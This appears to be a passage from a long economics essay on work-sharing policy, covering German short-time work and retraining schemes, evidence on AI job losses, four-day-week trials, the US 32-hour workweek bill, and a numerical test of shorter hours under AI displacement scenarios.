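German industrial production has been falling for years, especially in cars, chemicals, machinery and metalworking. Fitzenberger and colleagues at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the federal employment agency, mention Chinese competition, American tariffs and high energy costs among the causes. In autumn 2025, the IAB forecast that industry would lose 132,000 jobs that year and another 74,000 in 2026.

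The government's first extension to 24 months ran until the end of 2025. A new ordinance, the *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), renewed it until 31 December 2026. The government said that firms needed to plan ahead during economic weakness, geopolitical uncertainty and structural change. It told the Bundestag that it aimed to avoid dismissals and keep skilled workers. In its draft ordinance, it argued that otherwise experienced staff would become unemployed, and firms would have to recruit and train new people when work picked up.

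Fitzenberger and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes the work will come back. They accept that nobody can know in advance whether a shock is temporary, but they see strong signs that this one is largely structural. German manufacturers have lost much of their technological lead over foreign competitors, and energy will probably remain expensive. During the pandemic, longer support went mostly to hotels, restaurants and other services, which could expect their customers to return. The same support for manufacturers could keep workers in jobs with no future and slow the growth of firms that need those workers. As the earlier comparison of job insurance with unemployment insurance suggested, short-time work suits temporary shocks better than structural ones.

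The government strengthened the objection when it justified the extension partly by citing structural change, because a firm can claim short-time pay only if its loss of work is temporary.

The IAB researchers also rely on the 2012 study, which Wolter co-wrote, and they acknowledge its main limitation, which is that the euro crisis did not cause the deep German recession many had feared. The economy soon recovered and a long employment boom followed, so firms whose support had ended had good reason to keep their staff, and workers who left could easily find other jobs. The present weakness is probably more serious, so an extension could save more jobs now than it did then. It could also waste more money if those jobs disappear anyway when the support ends.

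The IAB also argues that employers will still be short of skilled workers because the population is ageing, so people who lose their jobs should find new ones quickly once the economy improves. However, Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarkt im November 2026* (2026) puts unemployment at 2.94 million, 51,000 more than a year earlier, despite a slight economic recovery. A skilled machine operator may still find work fairly easily, but the argument is less convincing than it was during the boom of the 2010s.

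The Bundesagentur für Arbeit, Germany's employment agency, called the extension understandable but warned that long claims create more work for officials, who check every claim after it ends, and for employers, whose payroll software may not allow corrections that far back. The DGB (2025), Germany's main union federation, asked whether the federal budget could cover the added cost so that the agency would have enough money for its other work.

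So far the scheme is too small for the extension to have much effect on national unemployment. Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarkt im Oktober 2026* (2026) reports 98,000 people on short time for economic reasons in August, down from about 164,000 a year earlier and six million at the pandemic peak. If employers had dismissed all 98,000 instead, registered unemployment would have been about 3% higher. The fall over the past year does not show that these firms have recovered, because a firm also leaves the scheme when it dismisses its short-time workers or closes.

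Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Befristete Verlängerung der Bezugsdauer von Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), an instruction to the agency's staff, states that the limit will return from 24 months to 12 on 1 January 2027, even for firms that have not used all 24 months. A firm in its fifteenth month of support in December 2026 would therefore lose it in January, while one in its eighth month could continue for another four. The government could still change this at short notice, since it made both of its earlier decisions in December.

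Some manufacturers have cut hours without public money. In November 2024 the car-parts maker Bosch said that about 10,000 of its German employees on 38- to 40-hour contracts would move to 35 hours, with a proportional cut in pay. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 35 loses 12.5% of her pay. If all 10,000 had worked 40 hours, the cut would have equalled 1,250 full-time jobs. Shorter hours were one of several measures Bosch used to save money, and it was planning thousands of job cuts at the same time. Volkswagen's 1993 agreement, by contrast, cut hours more deeply and ruled out redundancies.

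### Retraining people or moving them

Germany has other schemes for jobs that will not come back. The oldest still in use is the transfer company, which developed from the structural short-time pay that East German firms used after reunification. Workers whose jobs are about to disappear can give up their contract and spend up to 12 months in a separate company that trains them and helps them look for work. The employment agency pays them the same share of lost net pay as in ordinary short-time work, even if they work no hours. Their old employer usually pays their social contributions and often adds to the benefit.

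One risk of ordinary short-time work is that a worker in a failing plant may wait for a job that no longer exists. This arrangement avoids that risk, but she has to give up her protection against dismissal, and it works only if another employer hires her within the year.

IG Metall's *That's why we need the Transformation Short-Time Work Allowance* (2019) proposed a scheme for workers who would stay at the same firm. At the time, Volkswagen was moving to electric cars and Bosch was cancelling shifts at its diesel plants. A firm that was changing its products would draw short-time pay while production was low, and its workers would use the free hours to train for new tasks. The employer and the works council would choose the courses together, and the employment agency would pay the allowance. The union argued that this would cost society less than dismissing workers and supporting them while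 unemployed.

This suits a plant that will need about as many workers after the change as before. If building electric cars takes fewer workers, training the whole workforce for the new production line still leaves some without a job there. In its description, the union mentions the danger of job losses, but its solution is to train people for their present employer.

In April 2024, Germany introduced a training allowance, the *Qualifizierungsgeld*, which replaces the net pay that workers lose while they train, at the same rates as short-time pay. The employer pays for the courses. A firm can use the allowance only if structural change creates a need for training among at least a fifth of its staff, or a tenth in firms with fewer than 250 employees. It also needs an agreement with its union or works council. Unlike short-time pay, the allowance doesn't require a shortage of work, so a busy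 firm can use it before its old products stop selling.

It is too early to know how many jobs this approach can save. The government told the Bundestag that it could not yet judge how its support for training people in work affects job security, given the short period and the number of cases. It was not planning further laws on such training.

Few workers have trained during ordinary short-time work. Fitzenberger and colleagues report that in the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5% of short-time workers used the free hours for training, and only 10% of firms on short time offered it. From early 2022 to mid-2024 the state refunded part of the social contributions for workers who trained, but only a small share of firms took part. A firm that hopes for new orders next month may not want to commit its staff to a long course, and it may worry that trained workers will leave for a competitor. Extending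 the subsidy does not by itself solve either problem.

The IAB researchers suggest making training a condition of support after about six months. France and Spain combined short-time work with training more successfully than Germany during the pandemic, and Spain also gave short-time workers incentives to move to other employers. There is no reliable evidence yet on how well these rules worked. A compulsory course could waste time if the employer chooses it mainly to keep the subsidy.

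In July 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill that would make changing jobs easier. *Beschäftigte sollen leichter neue Jobs erproben können* (Knauth, 2026) reports that workers could try a job at another firm for up to four weeks, or six in exceptional cases, without resigning from their own. The labour ministry gives the example of Miriam, a mechatronics technician at an opencast coal mine whose job will disappear within two years. With her manager's agreement, she spends four weeks at a company that runs solar and wind parks, where she and the company find out what further training she would need.

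Experts disagreed about the bill at a parliamentary hearing in October, according to the Bundestag's *Modernisierung und Digitalisierung der Arbeitsförderung* (2026). Sylvia Rietenberg, a Green member of parliament, welcomed parts of it but said it left open how Germany would support workers through AI, decarbonisation and wider economic change. A trial helps someone like Miriam, who already has skills that employers in another industry want, more than it helps someone who needs two years of training before another employer would consider her.

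### Making firms pay for long use

Fitzenberger and colleagues would also charge firms more for using short-time work for a long time. One way is to raise the employer's share of the benefit each month. Another is experience rating, which Cahuc and colleagues also recommend. Under it, heavy users would pay higher contributions, or repay some of the money, after business recovers. American states finance unemployment benefits in a similar way, charging employers more after they dismiss many people. The IAB researchers stress that firms must know about the later charge before they apply, or it cannot influence their decision.

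The worker whose benefit is €576 a month, or €13,824 over 24 months, illustrates how the two differ. One government might charge the firm nothing for the first six months, 20% of the benefit for the next six and 40% in the second year. Another might charge nothing during the slump but later recover a quarter of what it paid.

| When the firm stops using support | Rising employer share | Experience rating |
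|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | €0 | €864 |
| After 12 months | €691 | €1,728 |
| After 24 months | €3,456 | €3,456 |

Both firms pay the same for two years of support. If the employer's share of the cost rises over time, short use is free and each additional month is more expensive, so a firm has to reconsider regularly whether the job is worth keeping. But like any immediate charge, a rising share is hardest on sound companies that are short of cash.

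Experience rating avoids that problem and discourages unnecessary short claims as well as long ones. But a firm that closes never pays the later bill, so one that expects to close has no reason to worry about it. This matters more in a declining industry, where many of the heaviest users may close, than in a temporary recession, when most firms that use the scheme survive to repay the money. A government that relied on experience rating alone would therefore have the least influence over the firms most likely to be keeping people in jobs without a future.

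## AI job losses and the new proposals for a shorter week, 2025 to 2026

German manufacturers using short-time work can identify the orders they have lost, but AI's effect on employment is much harder to find in official figures. Much of the recent evidence comes from the United States, as do the best-known proposals to shorten the working week in response to AI.

### Employment in late 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States, but the rate did not fall because of hiring. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so the number with jobs hardly changed.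 Some of those who left the labour force may have given up on finding work, though the Bureau counted only 328,000 people who had stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available for them. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink a labour force. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, read the same figures as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire.

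National totals can hide losses in particular occupations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations whose exposure to AI rose sharply with occupations that had similar workforces but a smaller rise in exposure. Over three years, it found no significant difference in employment or unemployment. Its central estimate is that employment fell 1.9% for each standard deviation of extra exposure, with a 95% range from a fall of nearly 5% to a rise of 1%. This range excludes a collapse in employment but includes losses large enough to matter to people in those occupations. In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard found little effect on pay or hours.

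Young workers seem to be doing worse. The AI company Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework*, cites two studies as evidence that entry-level employment has grown more slowly in the most exposed occupations. The studies are Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) and Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), and Anthropic itself published the second. The overall effect on employment could still be small. If workers under 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 15%, employment in the occupation falls by only 1.2%, which is too little to detect in a comparison with such a wide margin of error.

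The sociologist Juliet Schor, a well-known academic supporter of a four-day week, told a Senate committee that the evidence on AI job losses was mixed. Schor (2025) cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that found unemployment rose most between 2022 and 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The link was stronger when the researchers used data on actual AI adoption. But programmers and other technology workers rank high on most measures of exposure, and technology companies had other reasons to stop hiring after the pandemic boom.

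### Jobs that firms never fill

Suppose an accounting firm employs 1,000 people. Each year 120 of them retire or leave, and the firm hires 120 graduates. AI then lets it do the same work with 950 people. The firm hires 70 graduates instead of 120 and dismisses nobody.

Short-time work cannot help here, because nobody at the firm has lost hours and the firm has nothing to claim. The 50 graduates it did not hire have no employer to apply for them and no lost pay for a benefit to replace. They may not qualify for unemployment insurance either, which usually requires a record of earlier work. A redundancy ban like Volkswagen's would not help them, and a subsidy for keeping existing staff would pay the firm for people it was keeping anyway. Any of the 50 who stay at university for another year don't count as unemployed.

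A shorter week could in principle help new graduates. If the firm cut the week from 40 hours to 38 for all 1,000 people, it would need as many staff as before and could go on hiring 120 graduates a year. But its present employees would have to give up 5% of their pay to help people they have never met, or the firm would have to pay 5% more per hour. Volkswagen's workers gave up pay to save their own jobs, so the French law of 1998 is a better model here. Firms had to raise employment by 6% to receive its early subsidy, and a condition of that kind helps people outside the firm.

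### Does AI shorten the week by itself?

AI saves people time. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in the early summer of 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the average saving was 1.4%. Less experienced workers saved more, by about 1.9 percentage points for a 20-year difference in experience.

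The time saved in the survey does not amount to a shorter week, because the survey's measure of "working time" leaves out breaks and idle time. Someone can finish her report an hour early and still sit at her desk until six. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output, and conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. That is plausible but not certain, because people estimated both their time savings and their output, and errors in either would weaken the correlation. More than a third of users also reported that their output had fallen, partly because they were not yet used to the tools.

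If Suh and Oh are right, nobody can share the spare hours because employers don't know they exist. An employer who finds out can shorten the week, ask for more work or cut staff.

One company told its software developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked their activity through the timestamps on their code and reviews. After they adopted AI, their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, their weekend activity rose from 0.3 to 0.6 days a month, and the share of their activity at unusual hours rose from 7% to 11%. According to the paper, these figures overstate any increase in hours, since someone who produces more code leaves more timestamps, but they give no sign that the developers worked less.

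The comparison of occupations gives a similar result. The average work week became about 12 minutes longer in occupations where exposure to AI rose more. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* attributes this to a smaller share of part-time jobs and a different mix of workers, so individuals were not necessarily working longer.

History also suggests that technology does not determine how much productivity growth people take as shorter hours. Schor calculates that Americans took less than 8% of theirs this way between 1973 and 2019, while the share in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France was between 25% and 38%. Those countries had much the same technology as the United States, so the difference must come mostly from bargaining, law, taxes and what people wanted.

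Dan Schawbel, who has studied the four-day week for seven years and favours it, expects American employers to fill any time that AI frees with new tasks. In *AI will not give you Fridays off* (2026), he quotes Mark Dixon, the head of IWG, who argues that firms under cost pressure cannot pay the same wages for fewer hours or pass the expense on to customers. IWG rents out offices, which people use less on a four-day week. However, The Washington Post, in a report quoted on Slashdot, found companies that say AI saves them enough time to start or keep a four-day week, and Schor expects more firms to move that way gradually.

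### Why a firm may not cut hours alone

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) turns Dixon's argument about competition into a formal model. Suppose two rival firms each have 100 people who work 40 hours a week for a weekly wage of €1,000. Their customers spend a total of €400,000 a week, whatever the price, and each firm's share of that money equals its share of output. Each hour of work also costs €10 for energy and equipment. AI then raises output per hour by 25%. A firm can cut its week to 32 hours and produce as much as before, or stay at 40 hours and produce 25% more.

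Dasdan's model contains only these two choices. The last row of the table adds the option of dismissing a fifth of the staff.

| Weekly profit of one firm | Rival cuts to 32 hours | Rival stays at 40 hours and expands |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts to 32 hours | €68,000 | €45,778 |
| Stays at 40 hours and expands | €82,222 | €60,000 |
| Dismisses 20 people, same output | €88,000 | €65,778 |

In the two-choice version, a firm earns €14,222 more by expanding than by shortening the week, whatever its rival does. So both expand, and each earns €60,000. If both had shortened the week, each would have earned €68,000 and their workers would have had eight more free hours a week.

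Dasdan proves when this happens. Expansion by every firm is the only stable outcome if, for each firm,

*cH* < *r* × *α* × *σ*(1 − *σ*) / [*σ* + *α*(1 − *σ*)]

Here *c* is the running cost per hour, *H* the firm's total hours before the productivity gain, *r* the customers' total spending, *σ* the firm's market share and *α* the new productivity as a multiple of the old. In the example the left side is €40,000 and the right side about €111,000, so the condition holds. It would fail only if running costs rose above about €28 an hour.

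The model may understate the benefit of expansion to society. When both firms expand, customers get 25% more goods for the same money, but Dasdan doesn't count their gain. The model also overstates the case for shorter hours because it leaves out dismissals. In this example, a firm does best by dismissing workers whether its rival shortens the week or expands.

A law that applies to both firms removes the penalty for going first, which is the best economic argument for legislating a shorter week instead of leaving it to employers. But a national law does not bind foreign competitors, which worried German metal firms in the 1980s. Anthropic similarly says that if disruption became severe, it would support rules to slow the pace at which AI displaces people, but only if they applied to every firm, because one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not".

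Still, hundreds of firms have cut hours on their own and survived. Most of the proposals for a 32-hour week draw on their experience.

### The four-day-week trials

In 2022 the nonprofit 4 Day Week Global began organising trials in which employees receive 100% of their pay for 80% of their time, on condition that they still deliver 100% of their output. Schor leads the research, and by the summer of 2024 her team had studied 245 organisations with more than 8,700 employees. Each organisation gets two months of coaching and then tries the new schedule for six months. Employees answer a survey before the trial and again after three, six, twelve and twenty-four months.

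Employees liked the four-day week. Meeropol (2026), an economist who reviewed the results, reports that 69% had less burnout and 42% had better mental health. Thirteen per cent said no amount of money would persuade them to go back to five days. Employers rated the trials 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 20 organisations, about a tenth, had dropped the four-day week after a year. Balint-Kurti reports that in a group of 203 companies, 182 continued after the six-month trial and 177 still have the schedule.

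Schor's *The Four-Day Workweek* describes two ways firms managed this. Marketing agencies and other office-based firms recovered time they had been wasting, mostly in meetings. Restaurants, charities and healthcare providers had little time to waste, but their staff were exhausted. These employers gave staff more time off and gained from better service and fewer resignations. Schor's surveys found a very small and inconsistent rise in the pace of work, so she doubts that the firms just made people work faster.

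The design limits what anyone can conclude from this:

- The firms volunteered, and usually the managers had the idea. A firm that expected a four-day week to fail would not have signed up.
- Sixty per cent of the organisations had 25 or fewer employees. Most of the people were on salaries, and only a quarter lacked a college degree.
- Goldberg (2025), in *Book Review*, notes that the researchers used a comparison group but did not assign firms to it at random.
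- Most of the outcomes are people's own answers, and employees who want to keep their Fridays have a reason to give good ones.

In Portugal, only the firms that the law forced to shorten the week lost jobs and sales, which shows how much it can matter whether firms choose the change. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), Bolt gave up its four-day week, citing gaps in execution, and the British web-hosting firm Krystal did so after falling behind on customer service.

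Schor accepts that the sample is not representative but, according to Balint-Kurti, says the United States has hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized white-collar firms like those in the trials. She thinks the model suits manufacturing less well, because foreign competition has already forced factories to cut most wasted time. Meeropol makes the same point about assembly lines, which would need extra people to keep running if every worker took another day off. He adds that American employers would resist hiring them because each new employee needs health insurance, and suggests that a national health system would reduce this resistance.

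### What the trials show about jobs

A shorter week creates jobs in only one case here, the assembly line that has to hire. In the others, output and staff both stay constant. A firm with 100 people goes from 4,000 hours a week to 3,200 and still employs 100. It doesn't need to hire because higher output per hour makes up for the whole cut. If fewer people resign, the firm will have fewer openings for outsiders.

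The same arrangement can save jobs if AI has already freed a fifth of everyone's time. The employer may then have to choose between 100 people on 32 hours and 80 people on 40. Schor told the senators that large productivity gains from AI will "turbocharge layoffs and unemployment" if the week does not get shorter. She asked why employers would keep people whose work is disappearing.

The trials cannot test this claim, because most of the firms in them were not planning dismissals. Many joined because they had trouble finding and keeping staff, and they found ways to save time so that staff could take the day off. An employer that has bought software to reduce its wage bill already has the savings, and the comparison of profits above suggests why it might prefer to keep them. A useful trial would recruit firms where AI has cut the work and managers are considering dismissals, randomly assign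 some of them to a shorter week, and measure hires and departures as well as burnout.

### Where the figure of 35 million comes from

In September 2026 Fortune credited Schor with an estimate that AI could let 35 million American workers, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. The estimate almost certainly comes from the British think tank Autonomy. Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) published the same numbers for the United States, with 2033 as the end date.

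*Millions could be working a four-day week by 2033 thanks to AI* (Hurst, 2023) describes the method behind Autonomy's matching estimate for Britain. The researchers started with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.5% a year. Over ten years that compounds to 16%, enough to cut a 40-hour week to about 34.5 hours. A four-day week of 32 hours requires a gain of 25%, so the average gain would be too small. The researchers therefore combined the forecast with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. They estimated above-average gains for jobs with many tasks that a language model can speed up, and some of these gains were large enough for a four-day week.

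Garcia and colleagues estimate that 35 million people, or 28% of the workforce, could move to a four-day week, and that 128 million, or 71%, could work at least 10% less. The two percentages cannot refer to the same workforce, because 35 million is 28% of 125 million and 128 million is 71% of 180 million. Garcia and colleagues also treat a 10% productivity gain as enough for a 10% cut in hours, but it allows a cut of only 9.1% without reducing output. If they calculated the four-day-week estimate the same way, they included workers with a 20% gain, who could cut their hours by only a sixth when a four-day week requires a cut of a fifth.

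Even if the figure is correct, it shows only what is possible. It assumes that workers take the whole gain as time off, leaving nothing for higher pay, profits or the AI supplier. Autonomy accepts this, saying in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions* that its paper "identifies an opportunity and not a destiny", and that the outcome will depend on government policy and the strength of unions, among other things. The estimate is also three years old, and AI has improved so much since then that the potential gain may now be larger.

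If employers used the same productivity gain to lay off a fifth of those 35 million people, 7 million would lose their jobs, about as many as are unemployed in the United States today.

### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act

On 8 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill to amend the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set the 40-hour overtime threshold. Takano first introduced the bill in 2021. The threshold would fall in steps, reaching 32 hours four years after the bill became law (Sataua 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers...*). Employers could still schedule longer weeks if they paid overtime, but they could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. They would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. The daily rule would make it expensive to schedule 40 hours as four ten-hour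 days, a practice that Schor says is spreading faster than the 32-hour week.

Whether the bill would create jobs depends on how overtime is calculated. A worker who earns $1,000 for 40 hours makes $25 an hour. If her employer moves her to 32 hours, she still gets $1,000, so her hourly pay rises to $31.25. If the employer keeps her at 40 hours, the last eight become overtime.

- With overtime based on the old rate of $25, the 40-hour week costs $1,100. That is only $100 more than the 32-hour week, or $12.50 for each extra hour. No employer would hire someone new at $31.25 an hour instead.
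- With overtime based on the new rate of $31.25, the 40-hour week costs $1,375. The last eight hours cost $375, compared with $250 plus fixed costs for hiring. Hiring is then cheaper if the fixed costs of a new 32-hour employee are below $500 a week.

Under the first reading, millions of people would get a 10% raise with no change in their hours. Only the second reading gives employers a reason to shorten the week and hire more people.

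On either reading, an employer who shortens the week faces a 25% rise in hourly pay over four years, or 5.7% a year. American hourly wages are already growing by 3% a year, so employers could absorb about half of the increase by freezing weekly pay. A freeze would keep a promise of no loss in pay only in dollar terms, because prices are rising by 3.7% a year and a frozen $1,000 would lose more than an eighth of its purchasing power in four years.

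Productivity gains from AI are supposed to cover the other half of the cost, but the bill is poorly matched to the workers whose productivity AI has raised. It applies to "nonexempt" employees, who are mostly paid by the hour, and excludes most salaried managers and professionals. In the Korean survey, managers, professionals and office staff used AI the most, while service and manual workers used it much less. The four-day-week trials also involved mainly salaried staff. A warehouse or care home would therefore have to pay 25% more per hour for work that AI has hardly changed. In Portugal, a much smaller rise in hourly pay reduced employment in the affected firms.

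Supporters reply that workers have already earned the shorter week. *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Mark Takano, states that productivity has risen by 93.2% since 1979 and wages by only 33.7%. This is a serious argument about fairness, and highly profitable firms could afford to make up some of the difference. But the employers who profited most over those four decades are not necessarily the ones who would have to pay now. Schor makes a more practical case for a law. She told the Senate that Americans have worked five days a week for 85 years, and that they needed government help to get the five-day week too.

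The AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and several other large unions endorse the new bill. The AFL-CIO is the successor to the federation that backed the thirty-hour bill in 1932. The new bill is unlikely to pass. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) gave the idea little chance in Congress, and Republicans still control both houses.

### OpenAI's pilots and a union contract

In April 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a 13-page policy paper that suggests pilot programmes for a 32-hour week that would keep output constant without cutting pay (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI proposes four-day workweek to share AI productivity gains*, 2026). It also proposes incentives for firms to keep and retrain staff, higher taxes on capital, and a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth (Angelo, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, 2026). OpenAI calls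 the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for the paper (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

The pilots would repeat the design of the earlier trials, so they would create no vacancies. They could be more informative than those trials if the organisers chose firms where AI had reduced the amount of work. OpenAI has an interest in the result because a shorter week at full pay would make its products more popular with the people who have to use them, at no cost to the company. Employers in the pilots would have to pay for both the software and the day off out of the same productivity gain.

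Employees of the fundraising website Kickstarter have put the same bargain into a union contract. Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?* quotes the clause, which provides a 32-hour week at full pay if workers maintain full productivity, and reports that the workers went on strike to defend it. A contract gives them more security than a pilot that managers can end after six months, but the employer could still argue that the four-day week no longer applies if productivity falls. The article urges other unions to demand shorter hours in return for the gains from AI, because it expects companies to use those gains to cut jobs. However, few American private-sector workers belong to a union, so not many could win such a contract.

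### Anthropic's retention credits

Anthropic's June 2026 framework contains no measure to shorten the working week. It sorts policies by how high unemployment rises, with tiers at about 5%, about 10% and above all historical peaks. The United States had an unemployment rate of 4.0% in November, so it has not gone beyond the first tier.

The closest measure to work-sharing in that first tier is a proposed multi-year tax credit for firms that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into substantially different roles. A shorter week divides the old work among the same people, whereas the credit pays the firm to find them new work. The credit has an advantage when AI has taken over a task for good, because people learn to do something else instead of doing less of a job that is disappearing. It fails if the firm has no other work for them. A bank that no longer needs 200 call-centre staff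 may have room for only 30 of them in other departments, and a credit large enough to make it keep the rest would pay for idle time.

Anthropic itself warns of fraud and cites the Italian study of short-time work as evidence that such incentives can preserve jobs but also prop up firms with low productivity. Firms already move people between roles without a subsidy, so some of the money would probably pay for moves they would have made anyway. Like short-time work subsidies, the credit goes to firms for people they already employ. The framework suggests monthly payments for young people who cannot find a first job, but only in its second tier, when unemployment has reached about 10%.

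Anthropic also warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, by tying people's incomes more closely to their jobs when that link needs to loosen. The framework does not discuss shorter hours in this context, but the objection applies to them too. Work-sharing keeps wages as the main way of distributing income, so it needs enough paid work for everyone to earn a living from a share of it. Supporters of a shorter week see the link between income and work as its main advantage, because people keep a job, colleagues and some bargaining power, which a monthly payment from the state would not give them.

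## Would work-sharing hold against AI displacement? A test with numbers

How much paid work would be left to share depends on what AI takes over and how fast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the United States up to the start of 2030. It assigns no probabilities to them, but it gives figures for unemployment, pay and income shares, which are enough to test whether a shorter working week could prevent mass unemployment.

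### Three scenarios for 2030

The model splits workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who make up 62% of employment, have management, professional, sales or office jobs. Everyone else, such as electricians, cooks and lorry drivers, does work that AI does not directly affect. When AI does part of the cognitive work, the economy produces more, which raises demand for electricians and cooks. Employers want fewer cognitive workers, so some have to change occupation. Unemployment rises because a programmer cannot quickly become an electrician, and because cognitive workers' pay falls slowly. Each year their pay closes half the gap to the level at which they would all find jobs.

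| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does without a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| National output, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
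| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves and employers who adopt them quickly. When Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and fed the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario.

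The model leaves out recessions, government responses and the chance that laid-off workers spend less and other people lose their jobs as a result. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would cut jobs in the occupations that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. Anthropic reports that economists who read a draft disagreed about the range. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme case was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The extreme scenario is best used as a stress test.

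### How short the week would have to be

In the extreme scenario, 82.1% of cognitive workers still have jobs. If all cognitive workers shared the remaining work equally, each would work 82.1% of 40 hours, or 32.8 hours, a cut of 17.9%. Some people are always between jobs, so work-sharing only needs to bring cognitive unemployment down to its normal 2.9%, which takes a cut of 15.4%.

The same calculation for the whole workforce gives a much smaller cut in hours. Unemployment has to fall from 11.9% to its normal 3.8%, so for every 100 people in the workforce, the work of 88.1 has to be shared among 96.2, and everyone's week gets 8.4% shorter.

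| Week that restores normal unemployment | Only cognitive workers share | All workers share |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 40 h | 39 h 58 min |
| Substantial | 39 h 20 min | 39 h 40 min |
| Extreme | 33 h 49 min | 36 h 38 min |

The first two scenarios require only trivial cuts in working hours. In the substantial scenario, cognitive workers' weekly hours would fall by less than the one hour France cut from its workweek in 1982.

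The economy-wide figure for the extreme scenario is misleading because it assumes that workers are interchangeable. An electrician would work three and a half fewer hours a week so that an unemployed market analyst could take over those hours. But in this scenario employers can't find enough electricians. Pay outside the cognitive occupations is a third higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment there is below normal. Shortening those workers' weeks would leave work undone without giving the analyst a job. The cut has to fall on cognitive workers, whose hours would drop by nearly twice the economy-wide figure.

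### What happens to pay

Suppose a law cuts cognitive workers' hours from 40 to 32.8 a week and keeps their weekly pay the same. Their hourly pay then rises by 21.8%, while the market wage for their work is 11.5% below what it would have been.

The number of hours employers then want depends on the elasticity of labour demand. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, so at a given level of output, a 1% rise in the cognitive wage reduces the cognitive hours employers want by about 0.5%. The full effect in their model is slightly larger. When pay adjusts very slowly, the cognitive wage ends up 16% higher than in the main version and cognitive employment 9% lower, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6.

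At 0.5, employers want 9.4% fewer hours than before the law. Since each employee works 32.8 hours, 9.4% of cognitive workers remain unemployed, compared with 17.9% if nobody had shared anything. So even an expensive shorter week would roughly halve unemployment, if demand really is this insensitive to cost. In general, the share of cognitive workers with jobs would be 0.821 raised to the power of the elasticity:

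| Elasticity of labour demand | Cognitive unemployment after the cut, full pay compensation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.4% |
| 0.6 | 11.2% |
| 1 | 17.9% |
| 1.5 | 25.6% |

Evidence from actual cuts in working hours is closer to the bottom of this table. West German industry in the 1980s behaved as if the elasticity were about 1, and Portuguese firms in the 1990s as if it were about 1.5. Those cuts were much smaller, and employers facing a labour market transformed by AI might react differently. I would still not build a policy on an elasticity of 0.5, especially since AI gives employers an unusually good substitute for labour that has become more expensive.

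Employers decide whether to pay for another hour of work by comparing its cost with what that hour adds. In the extreme scenario, AI does much of the same work as cognitive workers, so another hour from one of them adds less than before, and their wages fall. Average output per hour is still about 45% higher than it would be without AI, because total hours fall by 8% and output is 32% higher. That is twice the rise that full pay compensation requires. The money for full pay therefore exists, but as profit, and employers have no reason to spend it on hours that add less than they cost.

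Now suppose pay falls in proportion to hours. The hourly cost of labor doesn't change, so employers want the same total hours as before, and in theory every cognitive worker has a job. But each worker's weekly wage is 27% below its no-AI level, because the hourly wage is 11.5% lower and each works 17.9% fewer hours.

That is a large loss, but workers do worse if wages adjust instead of hours. In a run where cognitive pay falls immediately to the market-clearing level, cognitive unemployment is only 2.6%, but pay for a full 40-hour week is 42% below its no-AI level. Work-sharing leaves people with more money and seven more free hours a week because of the cartel effect that Marimon and Zilibotti described. When the elasticity is below 1, reducing total hours raises workers' total earnings. This advantage disappears when the elasticity is above 1.

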